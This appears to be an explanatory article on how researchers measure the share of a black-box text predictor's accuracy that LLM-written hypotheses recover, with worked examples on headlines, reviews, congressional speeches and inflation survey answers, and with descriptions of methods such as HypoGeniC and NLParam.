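# How much of a black-box text predictor's accuracy can be recovered by readable hypotheses written by language models

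## Text predictors, readable hypotheses and the gap between them

A text predictor is a statistical model that takes a piece of writing and estimates an outcome associated with it, such as which of two headlines more people will click, how many stars a reviewer gave a restaurant, or which party a speaker belongs to. The accurate ones are called black boxes because they work on long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers what in the text mattered. A readable hypothesis is a claim that a property of the text, described in a short phrase such as "asks the reader a question", goes with the outcome. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write dozens of these hypotheses after reading examples. The question is how much of the black box's accuracy a small set of them can match.

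A black-box predictor is enough for a publisher choosing between two finished headlines, who needs only the winner. An editor training new writers needs to know why one headline beats another, and so does a researcher. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture for economists, argues that readable insights are portable: people can communicate them, teach them and build on them, and theories can carry over to new settings and small datasets where a black box may fail. People can also test a readable hypothesis directly. An editor who hears that questions lose clicks can write the same headline with and without a question and compare the clicks. Portability isn't guaranteed, though. A hypothesis that held for one website in 2014 may fail on another site today, and accuracy on more texts from the same source doesn't show whether it will.

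### Embeddings and the regressions on top of them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two points. In one of Dell and Rambachan's examples, child-protection case notes about domestic violence are close together and far from notes about housing conditions. Directions in this space can also carry meaning. In the textbook example, which uses single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Embeddings usually contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, according to *LDIR* (2025), which proposes shorter and more readable ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses an OpenAI model that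 returns 1,536.

A prediction from an embedding can be very simple. For a numerical outcome such as a star rating, a linear regression computes

ŷ = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₅₃₆e₁₅₃₆

where the e's are the text's 1,536 numbers, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Fitting the model means choosing b and the weights so that the squared errors on the training texts come out small, often with a penalty on large weights. For a yes/no outcome, a logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, call it s, and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88.

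The whole predictor consists of 1,537 numbers that anyone can print out, but they mean nothing to a reader. No one assigned a topic to the 812th entry of the embedding, so a reader can't tell from a weight of +0.4 on it what raised the prediction. The axes are also nearly arbitrary. If every embedding in the dataset were rotated in the same way, an ordinary linear regression fitted to them would make the same predictions with different weights.

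A deeper problem is that an embedding has to represent far more concepts than it has entries, so concepts share entries and a single entry responds to several unrelated things. This is called superposition. Dell and Rambachan compare a typical direction in the embedding space to an index that bundles many components. The texts at the two ends of such a direction differ in many ways at once, so reading them is of limited help in interpreting it. Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to separate the bundled components by rewriting an embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero.

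### Hypotheses as yes/no variables

Dell and Rambachan define a hypothesis as a function h that measures a named feature of a text x. It is often an indicator, with h(x) = 1 if the text has the feature and 0 otherwise. For example, "mentions plans to return to the restaurant" is a hypothesis if a person or model can judge whether it is true of any given review. Each judgment is an annotation. Twenty yes-or-no hypotheses turn a review of any length into twenty bits, which a regression can use just as it uses 1,536 decimals.

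Suppose a regression on two hypotheses gives

stars = 3.9 + 0.7 × (plans to return) − 1.6 × (complains of rude staff)

In this invented example, a review with neither property gets a prediction of 3.9, and a review with both gets 3.0. The weights here are interpretable. Among reviews with the same answer on returning, a complaint of rude staff is associated with 1.6 fewer stars. But this readable form loses detail, since a brief complaint about a waiter and a page of angry complaints both count as 1. The regression also gives each hypothesis one fixed weight, so it misses cases where two properties matter only in combination, unless the analyst adds a term for the combination.

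For headline pairs, the regression can use the difference between the two answers, which is +1 if only the first headline asks a question, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise.

Turning texts into vectors of answers is also useful outside hypothesis generation. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) builds entire embeddings this way and uses them in regressions that predict brain-scan readings. It notes that the language model has to answer the questions faithfully. Vague questions make this harder, since two annotators will disagree about whether a text "is interesting", and the disagreement adds noise to the regression. Twenty questions fit on a page, but several thousand would be hard to understand as a set, even if each one were readable. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) observes that methods built on detailed questions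 tend to need a great many of them, and proposes grouping them under a few general ones.

### AUC and R²

For yes/no outcomes, the measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two Republican speeches scores of 0.8 and 0.4 and two Democratic speeches scores of 0.6 and 0.3, where a higher score means "more likely Republican". Of the four Republican–Democrat pairs, the model orders three correctly and one wrongly (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so an AUC of 0.70 is two-fifths of the way from chance to perfection.

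A single hypothesis produces many ties because most texts get the same answer. If each tie counts as half, the hypothesis's AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often the property appears in positive cases and how often it appears in negative ones. A property found in 10% of Republican passages and 4% of Democratic ones therefore has an AUC of just 0.53, but if there are equal numbers of passages from each party, five out of every seven passages with the property are Republican. An AUC close to 0.5 is thus normal for a single hypothesis about a rare but informative property.

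For numerical outcomes the measure is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Four reviews have 1, 2, 4 and 5 stars. Their mean is 3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 10. A model predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4. Its squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which sum to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Predicting the mean every time gives an R² of 0, and a bad model can score below 0 on new texts. An AUC of 0.7 is not comparable to an R² of 0.7, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

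### Three recurring datasets

Movva and colleagues tested their method on three real collections of text, which provide much of the evidence on recovered accuracy. They divided each collection into a training set for fitting models and finding hypotheses, a validation set for choosing settings, and a held-out set used only for the final test.

| Dataset | One case | Outcome | Measure | Training | Validation | Held-out |
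|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines | Two headlines for one article | Which had the higher click rate | AUC | 8.8K | 1K | 4.4K |
| Yelp reviews | One restaurant review | 1 to 5 stars | R² | 200K | 10K | 10K |
| Congress speeches | Up to ten sentences of a speech | Republican or Democrat | AUC | 114K | 16K | 12K |

Upworthy was an American publisher famous for its enticing headlines. *When Curiosity Gaps Backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes an early success in which a video's plain title, giving the speaker's name and his subject, family, was replaced with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The company tested its articles by showing different "packages" of headline and image to randomly chosen visitors and counting clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) presents 32,487 of these experiments, run between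 January 2013 and April 2015. Across the archive, about 1.5% of the viewers assigned to a package clicked on it.

From each experiment with at least two headlines, Movva and colleagues took the ones with the highest and lowest click rates and shuffled their order. The task was to pick the one with the higher rate. They first dropped about 28,000 rows from June 2013 to January 2014, a period that covers 22% of the experiments. Matias (2024) explains that during this period a web cache probably served everyone the same package until it expired, then served the next one, so what people saw depended on when they visited. After the cut, 14,128 usable pairs remained. Because some headlines appeared in more than one experiment, Movva and colleagues also made sure that no headline was in both the training and held-out sets.

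These labels are noisy, partly because chance affects which headlines get the highest and lowest click rates in a test. Packages in the same test could also differ in their image, and Movva and colleagues describe matching headlines by test, not by image, so the images may explain part of a gap in clicks. A text model therefore shouldn't be expected to reach an AUC of 1, which is a good reason to judge hypotheses against the best available predictor rather than a perfect score.

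**Reviews.** Yelp (2017) released a large set of its reviews for personal and educational use. Movva and colleagues took a later edition, kept the 4.72 million reviews of businesses with a restaurant tag, and sampled from those at random. This should be the easiest of the three tasks, because the same person picks the stars and writes the text, usually to justify the rating. It is also the dataset where a hypothesis can most easily be predictive but obvious, such as "is unhappy with the meal" for low ratings.

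The third collection holds speeches from the 109th US Congress, which met from January 2005 to January 2007. Movva and colleagues removed speeches under 250 characters and kept only Republican and Democratic speakers (51.7% of the data is Republican). They cut longer speeches into chunks of ten sentences and used at most the first five chunks. All chunks of a speech went into the same split, because a model could otherwise do well on the held-out set by recognising other parts of speeches it had trained on. The held-out set has only one chunk per speech, so that a few long speeches cannot dominate the test.

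Of the three datasets, only the Upworthy headlines come from randomised experiments. Those experiments randomised which package a visitor saw, but not the features of the headlines, such as whether they contained a question. On all three datasets, a hypothesis that predicts the outcome therefore describes a correlation, though a causal reading has more support on Upworthy than on the other two.

### Older tools, and the order of the work

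Social scientists were looking for predictive features of text long before language models could describe them in sentences. Some methods compare how often two groups use each word or short phrase. Another, topic modelling, sorts documents into groups, either by which words occur together (as in LDA, from 2003) or by the closeness of their embeddings (as in BERTopic, from 2022). These tools take little compute and are still widely used, but they return lists of words or groups of documents that someone has to interpret. Movva and colleagues give the example of "oil companies", a phrase that an earlier study of Congress had linked to Democrats. A reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether the speakers were praising the companies or attacking them. The corresponding hypothesis from Movva and colleagues' own method, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", makes the criticism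 explicit. Adding 33 hypotheses to counts of the earlier study's 300 phrases also raised the AUC for predicting party from 0.61 to 0.74.

To measure recovered accuracy, researchers first fit a flexible predictor, usually a regression on embeddings, and use its AUC or R² on held-out texts as the benchmark. A language model then reads contrasting examples from the training set and proposes hypotheses. An annotator, now usually a second language model, judges whether each hypothesis holds for each held-out text. Twenty hypotheses and Yelp's 10,000 held-out reviews require 200,000 judgments. Finally, a regression on those judgments predicts the same outcome, and the researchers compare its accuracy with the benchmark after subtracting from both the score achievable by guessing without reading the text.

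## Setting the benchmark and calculating the recovered share

The comparison between the hypotheses and the benchmark predictor comes down to one ratio:

recovered share = (hypotheses − naive) / (benchmark − naive)

where each term is an AUC, an R² or another measure of accuracy on the same held-out texts, and "naive" is the score of a baseline that ignores the text. If guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, the hypotheses 0.65 and the benchmark 0.70, the share is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. The arithmetic is trivial. The hard part is choosing the baseline and the benchmark, because the same hypotheses with the same accuracy can come out at 50% or 80% depending on that choice.

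### Completeness in economics

Economists call this ratio completeness. It measures how much of the predictable variation in people's behaviour a theory captures. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) introduced the idea, and the standard reference is *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022). Accuracy alone doesn't measure this, because some things are much harder to predict than others. For example, 55% accuracy is very good for predicting whether a stock will rise but very bad for predicting where a planet will be.

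Their formula uses errors instead of accuracies:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

With squared errors this gives the same number as the R² version, because the divisor in R² cancels out of the ratio.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, the 2019 working-paper version by Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses data from an earlier experiment in which 179 Swiss students stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that everyone names the lottery's expected value gives a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reduces this to 67.38. No formula that takes only the lottery as input can be perfect, because different students gave different answers about the same lottery. To estimate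 the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues built a lookup table that predicts, for each lottery, the average answer in the training data. Its error was 65.58. The theory therefore achieves 36.43 of an estimated possible reduction in error of 38.23, a completeness of 95%. Predicting much better would require information about the students as well as the lotteries.

The lookup table works because there are about 178 answers for each lottery. Nearly every review or speech is unique, so a table of texts would have no row for a new one. Analysts of text instead use a machine-learning model as the benchmark, and Fudenberg and colleagues point out that such a model gives only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. A recovered share for text is therefore a share of what one model found, and the share of everything predictable in the text is the same or smaller.

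Completeness also depends on the data. One model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, in which one move was much better than the rest against an opponent playing at random. And a theory can score well just because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure for this, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit synthetic datasets. The closest measure in a hypothesis study is the number of hypotheses, which should always appear next to the recovered share, since recovering 80% with 20 hypotheses is much more impressive than doing so with 500.

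### A worked example with survey answers about inflation

Andre and colleagues, in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy* (2026), asked households to explain the inflation surge of 2021–22 in their own words. People read every answer and hand-coded the causes it mentioned, such as supply chains or government spending. Dell and Rambachan reanalysed these answers with the method of Movva and colleagues. They computed an embedding of each answer, used a sparse autoencoder to break the embeddings into features, and kept the 20 features that best predicted how much inflation each respondent expected. For each feature, a language model then compared answers with high activation to answers with zero activation and named the concept that distinguished them.

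The data contain 2,951 answers, of which 589 were held out. Every model in the comparison also includes ten structured variables.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| Structured variables only | 10 | 0.108 |
| Structured variables and 20 named concepts | 30 | 0.147 |
| Structured variables and 20 SAE features | 30 | 0.167 |
| Structured variables and hand-coded features | 489 | 0.184 |

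Dividing the R² of the named concepts by that of the hand-coding gives 0.147/0.184, or 80%. This is the wrong calculation for a question about the text, because it includes what the structured variables predict by themselves in the concepts' share. By the same method, the structured variables alone would get 0.108/0.184, or 59%, without using any text from the answers.

Subtracting the baseline gives

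(0.147 − 0.108) / (0.184 − 0.108) = 0.039 / 0.076 = 51%

which is the share that Dell and Rambachan report. With the SAE features as the benchmark, the calculation is

(0.147 − 0.108) / (0.167 − 0.108) = 0.039 / 0.059 = 66%

The 66% is the share of the SAE features' signal that remains in the named concepts. The SAE features recover about 78% of the hand-coding's gain (0.059/0.076), though Dell and Rambachan give 77%, presumably from unrounded figures. Multiplying 78% by 66% gives the final share of 51%. Of the 49 points missing from that share, about 22 were already missing from the SAE features. The other 26 or so were lost when a language model described the features in words and those descriptions were turned back into variables.

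The benchmark in this example is human coding rather than an embedding predictor, so the 51% doesn't measure how much of a black box's accuracy the concepts recover. The comparison leaves out a regression on the full embeddings, which might have scored above or below 0.184.

Hand-coding doesn't set an upper limit either. Some of the 20 concepts, such as blaming Biden by a nickname, pipeline shutdowns and government "giveaways", predicted expectations but didn't match any of the hand-coded features. The concepts could contain signal that the coders missed while lacking more than half of what the coders found. The 51% compares two totals and doesn't measure their overlap. To check, an analyst would put the concepts and the hand-coded features into one regression and see whether its R² exceeds 0.184.

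### Choosing the baseline

The chance baseline is 0.5 for AUC and 0 for R². For plain accuracy (the percentage of cases a model gets right), it is the score from always guessing the most common class, which can be well above 50%.

In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) used 200 econometrics abstracts that a team member had sorted by whether they matched that person's research interests. They held out 100 of them. Always guessing "no match" was right 71% of the time. The benchmark was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, which received the labelled training abstracts in its prompt and classified the held-out ones with 86% accuracy. The model also proposed five themes, such as a focus on causal inference, and scored the abstracts on them. A logistic regression on those scores reached 81% accuracy, so the recovered share is (81 − 71)/(86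 − 71), or 67%. Using 50% as the accuracy of guessing would have raised the share to 31/36, or 86%.

The recovered share also depends on the measure of accuracy. Modarressi and colleagues report F1 scores, which balance missed matches against false alarms. The theme regression has an F1 of 0.67, the benchmark has 0.74, and always guessing "no match" has 0. The same predictions recover 91% by F1, compared with 67% by accuracy. Any recovered share should therefore be reported with its measure, and shares based on different measures shouldn't be ranked together.

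Structured variables are the better baseline when the question is what the text adds to information people already have. An agency that knows a family's previous reports and the children's ages gains little from a hypothesis that amounts to "the family has been reported before". That hypothesis could recover a large share of the accuracy above a chance baseline, but almost none above a baseline that includes the structured variables. The structured variables then have to be in all three models, as they are in the inflation example. If only the benchmark includes them, the recovered share is lower because the hypotheses miss information that may not be in the text.

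An analyst who plans to use a structured baseline should also account for it when choosing hypotheses. Otherwise, many of the 20 selected features may repeat the structured variables. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by changing the selection step of Movva and colleagues' method to pick SAE features conditional on variables the researcher names.

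### Choosing the benchmark

Most studies choose from three kinds of benchmark:

- **A linear probe** is a regression on fixed embeddings. It is cheap and easy to reproduce, but it can only use what the embedding contains, and only in an additive way.
- **A fine-tuned model** is a language model whose own weights the analyst retrains to predict the outcome. With many labelled texts it will often beat a linear probe. With a few hundred it may just memorise them.
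- **A prompted language model** gets labelled examples in its prompt and classifies new texts directly. This can work with only 100 examples. But as Modarressi and colleagues note, their version returns only yes-or-no classifications and doesn't directly optimise any measure of accuracy. The model may also have seen the texts and their outcomes in training. Modarressi and colleagues made up their own labels to rule that out for the outcomes.

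A weak benchmark inflates the share. On one set of games, Fudenberg and colleagues' lookup table wrongly predicted 41% of moves, their model of play 49%, and guessing 66%. The model therefore achieved 17 of the table's 25 percentage points of improvement over guessing, making it 68% complete. Bagged decision trees, a standard machine-learning method they also tried, were wrong 45% of the time. With the trees as the benchmark, the same model's share would have been 17/21, or 81%.

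Too little training data has the same effect. In another of their experiments, people made up sequences of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Predicting a 50% chance of heads every time gives a squared error of 0.25. The better of two published theories got 0.2492. The lookup table got 0.2441 with all the data, so the theory was 14% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues also built the table from smaller samples. With 30% of the data, its error was 0.2479, and the same theory would have looked 38% complete against that benchmark. With 10% of the data, its error was 0.2592, worse than guessing, so the ratio would have been negative.

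A simple check for this problem is to train the benchmark on half of the training texts and then on all of them. If its accuracy is still rising, more data would probably raise it further and lower the share. It also makes sense to try several kinds of benchmark and keep the one that does best on the validation set. Choosing on the held-out set would favour a model that did well there by chance.

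A share can also exceed 100%. Modarressi and colleagues show that this is impossible in theory if the benchmark is the best possible predictor from the text, since hypotheses are computed from the text and can't add information to it. Real benchmarks aren't that good. A regression on 1,536 embedding entries has many more weights to estimate than a regression on 20 hypotheses, so it may overfit. It also uses only the embedding, while the annotator model reads the text itself. If a review says "great, another hour-long wait" and its embedding doesn't capture the sarcasm, no regression on the embedding can recover it, but an annotator model asked whether the reviewer is being sarcastic may well answer yes. A share of 105% therefore means that the embedding predictor wasn't the best possible one, and both models may have missed plenty of signal. A fine-tuned or prompted model is a fairer benchmark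 in that case, because it also reads the text.

The recovered share also depends on the quality of the annotations. When a person rather than Gemini scored the held-out abstracts on the same five themes from Modarressi and colleagues, accuracy rose from 81% to 85% and the share rose from 67% to 93%.

### Predicting the outcome or explaining the predictor's scores

The formula above measures how well the hypotheses predict the outcome, such as the stars on a review. An analyst can also measure how well they predict the benchmark's scores, meaning the number of stars the black box predicts for each review. To do this, the analyst regresses the scores on the annotations and reports the R².

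Both targets appear in research on explaining neural networks. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) define a completeness score that has the same structure as the economists' ratio, with random guessing as the baseline. The numerator uses the network's accuracy when its later layers receive only a set of concepts. They add that a variant without the network would measure how well the concepts explain the dataset. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same distinction and suggests looking for more concepts when the score is low.

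With an ideal predictor, the two targets give the same answer. Suppose the predictor's score s is the best possible prediction from the text, so that

outcome = s + noise

and the noise is unrelated to anything in the text. If a regression on the hypotheses explains 60% of the variation in s, it also explains 60% of whatever part of the outcome's variation s explains. A predictor with an R² of 0.40 then implies an R² of 0.24 for the hypotheses, and the recovered share is 0.24/0.40, which is 60% again.

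Real predictors learn irrelevant patterns from accidents in their training data. Suppose one such pattern accounts for 20% of the variation in a predictor's scores, and real signal accounts for the other 80%. Hypotheses that capture all of the signal but not the pattern would explain 80% of the variation in the scores, yet they would predict the outcome better than the predictor does, so the recovered share would exceed 100%. Someone auditing the predictor before a bank uses it needs to know about the pattern, so they should test the hypotheses against the scores, while someone studying why customers leave bad reviews should test them against the outcome.

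Dell and Rambachan quote two figures that measure different things. The 84% for child-protection case notes is a share of AUC above chance, and the 27% for mug shots is the share of variation explained in a predictor's own scores. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that case notes are easier to put into words than mug shots.

With either target, the share describes the whole set of hypotheses, and it doesn't always rise gradually as hypotheses are added. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme case in which the answer depends on whether the number of properties present is odd or even. Knowing all but one of the properties is no better than guessing, so the share stays at 0% until the last one is added, when it jumps to 100%. An ordinary regression without terms for combinations of properties would stay at 0% even with all of them.

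### Noisy outcomes and the interval around a share

Random noise in the outcome lowers every model's accuracy, but it doesn't bias the recovered share much. Suppose the hypotheses have an AUC of 0.70 and the benchmark has 0.80, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If 10% of the labels in each class are then flipped at random, each AUC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth, so the AUCs fall to 0.66 and 0.74. The share is 0.20/0.30 before and 0.16/0.24 after, or 67% both times. The share can therefore still be meaningful for outcomes as noisy as those in the headline tests.

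Noise makes the recovered share less precise, because sampling error makes up more of the benchmark's gain as that gain shrinks. If the hypotheses gain 0.010 and the benchmark gains 0.012, the share is 83%. If chance in the held-out set had moved each gain by 0.005 in opposite directions, the share would have been 29% or 214%.

The recovered share is very imprecise for the coin-flip data. The higher-scoring theory's gain over guessing was 0.0008, with a standard error of 0.0007. Dividing both by the lookup table's gain of 0.0059 gives a share of 14% with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, even if the table's gain is treated as exact. The other theory's share was 10%, and the difference between the two is too small to interpret given this error.

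Small held-out sets also make the recovered share imprecise. On the econometrics abstracts, Gemini beat the trivial rule by 15 abstracts out of 100. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it got about 20 right that the rule got wrong, and about 5 wrong that the rule got right. The standard error of that lead is nearly 5 abstracts, so the lead, which is the denominator of the share, could plausibly have been anywhere from 6 to 24. With a lead of 15, one abstract changes the share by almost 7 points, so the human-scored themes' 93% means that they got one abstract fewer right than the benchmark.

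The simplest way to put an interval around a share is to bootstrap it, which means recalculating it on many random resamples of the held-out set:

1. Keep the hypotheses, the annotations and the fitted models fixed. For each held-out text, save the outcome and the predictions of the baseline, the hypotheses and the benchmark.
2. Draw a new set of texts of the same size at random from the held-out set, with replacement, so that some texts appear twice and others not at all. If the texts come in groups, such as several reviews by one customer, draw whole groups.
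3. Calculate all three accuracies on this same draw, and then the share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the shares is a 95% interval.

Using the same draw for all three models is important because a draw with many hard texts lowers all three accuracies together, and much of that change cancels out in the ratio. With separate draws, the changes would not cancel in this way, and the interval would usually be too wide.

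If the benchmark's gain is close to zero or negative in more than a handful of draws, the percentiles of the ratio aren't worth much. It is better then to report the two gains separately, each with its own interval. An analyst who wants to know whether the share is above one half can also avoid dividing altogether, by bootstrapping

(hypotheses − naive) − 0.5 × (benchmark − naive)

and checking whether the interval lies above zero.

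Dell and Rambachan give no standard errors for the inflation example. A rough calculation, which assumes well-calibrated predictions and errors without extreme outliers, gives a standard error of about 0.015 for the concepts' gain of 0.039 and about 0.02 for the hand-coding's gain of 0.076. The standard error of the 51% share is then between 15 and 25 percentage points, depending on how much the concepts and the hand-coding overlap. A true share of 30% or 75% would be compatible with these data, and 589 held-out answers are too few to conclude much more than that the concepts recovered a substantial part of the signal.

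This kind of interval covers only chance variation in which texts ended up in the held-out set. Running the pipeline again on different training texts would produce different hypotheses, and perhaps a different share. Dell and Rambachan define a procedure's completeness as the average completeness of the hypothesis lists it produces over fresh draws of the data. The practical way to estimate it is to rerun everything on several random splits, with new hypotheses each time, and report how much the share varies.

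## Proposing hypotheses by showing labelled texts to a language model

The most direct way to get hypotheses is to show a language model texts with high and low outcomes and ask what separates them. Dell and Rambachan describe this as the simplest version of a general recipe, which goes roughly like this:

1. Take texts from the training set and give each one a score, either the outcome itself or a predictor's estimate of it. Pick one group with high scores and one with low scores.
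2. Put both groups in a prompt and ask the interpreter model for properties that are common in one and rare in the other.
3. Repeat with fresh texts until there are, say, 100 candidate sentences, and merge those that mean the same thing.
4. Have the annotator model check every candidate on a few thousand other training texts. Fit a regression on the answers and keep the 20 or so candidates that add most to its accuracy.

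Step 4 is essential because a language model will usually name some difference between any two groups of texts, even random ones. In one project that Dell and Rambachan cite, only 13 of 3,296 candidate hypotheses survived a correction for the number of tests. This approach predates today's large models. *Explaining Data Patterns in Natural Language with Language Models* (2023) proposed and filtered explanations using models of about 6 billion parameters, ranking each explanation by how well it worked as a prompt for predicting the data.

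Batista and Ross (2024), in *Words That Work*, used the Upworthy headlines to look for new insights for marketing researchers. According to Movva and colleagues, they prompted a language model with positive and negative examples and had people annotate headlines to validate each of the five resulting hypotheses. Human annotation is a stronger check than annotation by a second language model, which may interpret a vague phrase the same way as the first. But it is slow, so it is hard to screen hundreds of candidates this way.

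### Contrasting outcomes or predicted scores

Using the raw outcome in step 1 requires no extra model. It works well for Yelp reviews, because five-star and one-star reviews differ in obvious ways, but much less well when the outcome is noisy.

Suppose that 20% of headlines mention a surprise, and that 60% of these win their test, against 47.5% of the others. Then 24% of winners and 16% of losers mention a surprise. A prompt with ten winners and ten losers would contain, on average, 2.4 such headlines among the winners and 1.6 among the losers, which is too small a difference for a reader to pick out. Now suppose a predictor trained on thousands of headlines has learned that surprise helps. Of the tenth of headlines it scores highest, 60% might mention a surprise, compared with 5% of the tenth it scores lowest. Ten headlines from each group would then contain about six mentions against zero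 or one.

Dell and Rambachan usually prefer predicted scores, mainly because the predictor is meant to keep only the variation in the outcome that the text can explain, so that a headline that won by luck doesn't end up among the high scorers. But the analyst has to score texts that the predictor wasn't fitted on, since an overfitted model gives its own training texts scores close to their noisy outcomes. One way is to split the training set into five parts and score each part with a predictor fitted on the other four.

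The interpreter model can then find only patterns the predictor has learned. Some of these may be accidental, but step 4 should remove those if it tests candidates against the real outcome. Training a predictor also takes many labelled texts, so with only 200 abstracts, as in the econometrics example, contrasting texts by their raw labels is the sensible choice.

High and low scorers also tend to differ in many ways, some already known to the analyst. The solution is to compare texts that are alike on the known variables. In the child-protection study, the researchers predicted each case's risk from administrative data, sorted the cases into bins by that risk, and contrasted the notes with the highest and lowest text scores within each bin. This holds the predicted risk fixed but not every variable behind it. Two families can have the same predicted risk because one has earlier reports and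 the other has very young children, and a language model might still detect the earlier reports in the notes. With only one or two known variables, matching on them exactly is safer. The Upworthy pairs are already matched this way, since both texts in a pair are for the same article.

### HypoGeniC: rewards and wrong examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, doubted that a language model could make good use of many examples in a single long prompt. Their algorithm, HypoGeniC, uses a series of short prompts instead and works with raw outcomes:

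1. The language model reads a few labelled examples and writes an initial bank of hypotheses, such as "Tweets that include a link are less likely to be retweeted."
2. For each further training example, the algorithm takes the k hypotheses with the highest rewards. The language model predicts the example's label once with each of them, and the algorithm updates their rewards.
3. If enough of these predictions are wrong, the example goes into a pool of wrong examples.
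4. When the pool holds ten examples, the language model writes new hypotheses from them. The algorithm empties the pool and keeps the hypotheses with the highest rewards, old or new.

The reward comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide how often to play each of several slot machines with unknown payouts. For hypothesis i it is

rᵢ = accuracyᵢ + α √(log t / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of examples on which the algorithm has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of training examples so far, and α sets how much the algorithm favours hypotheses it has rarely tried. Take α = 0.5 and t = 100. A hypothesis that was right on 52 of 80 examples has an accuracy of 0.65 and a bonus of 0.12, for a reward of 0.77. One that was right on 6 of 10 has an accuracy of only 0.60 but a bonus of 0.34, for a reward of 0.94. The second one gets the next trial, because ten examples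 are too few to write it off.

Zhou and colleagues used 200 training examples and banks of 3 or 20 hypotheses. To test whether the updates help, they compared the full method with the best hypothesis from the initial bank. On headline pairs the updates raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points across three language models, but most of that came from GPT-3.5-turbo, whose accuracy rose from 44.0%, which is worse than guessing, to 63.7%. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points with Claude 2.1 and by 0.6 with Mixtral, and on 300 test pairs each accuracy has a standard error of almost 3 points. HypoGeniC's published figures are also the best results from several settings, so they overstate its accuracy. The updates probably help, but these data don't show by how much.

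They also report that accuracy on headlines would be 84.1% if one could pick the best hypothesis in the bank for each test example after the fact, and they take this as a sign of good hypotheses. The figure is arguably no evidence of that, because random guesses could score as high. Among three independent coin-flip guesses at a yes/no label, at least one is right 87.5% of the time.

The design is poorly suited to rare properties and noisy outcomes, partly because it rewards each hypothesis separately for its accuracy on all texts. Suppose a property appears in 2% of texts and gives the right answer for 80% of those, while the model guesses on the rest. The hypothesis is then right 50.6% of the time. A vague hypothesis that applies to 60% of texts and is right on 55% of those reaches 53%, so the bank keeps the vague one. Two paraphrases of the same good idea can also earn high rewards and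 take up two places in the bank.

The noise problem comes from the pool of wrong examples. If the best possible predictor can pick the winner of two headlines only 70% of the time, even a perfect bank of hypotheses will be wrong on 30% of pairs. Those pairs would fill the pool, and the language model would have to write new hypotheses from ten results that were due to chance.

HypoGeniC also puts hypotheses in the prompt of a language model that predicts the label, instead of using them as yes/no annotations in a regression, so the model's own knowledge of what people click on can affect the answer. To calculate a recovered share, an analyst should reduce each hypothesis to a yes/no property ("includes a link"), as Movva and colleagues did. *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, combines hypotheses from data with ideas from published research.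 This provides more candidate hypotheses but doesn't change how many texts the model can compare at once.

### NLParam: naming the units of a small network

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, let a numerical model find the patterns and use the language model to name them. Their method, which Movva and colleagues call NLParam, starts with a small network trained to predict the outcome from embeddings. The network has a bottleneck, meaning that all information about the text has to pass through K numbers, one for each hypothesis the analyst wants. Unit k has a vector vₖ as long as the embedding e, and its value on a text is the dot product

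zₖ = vₖ · e

which measures how closely the embedding points in the direction of vₖ. A logistic regression on the K values predicts the outcome. The loss to minimise is the sum, over the training texts, of −log(the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome).

After training, the method describes each unit in words. It sorts a sample of texts by zₖ and gives the sorted list to a language model, which proposes properties that become more common towards the end. An annotator model then checks the texts for each proposed property, and the method keeps the properties whose yes/no answers correlate best with zₖ (five per unit in the original experiments).

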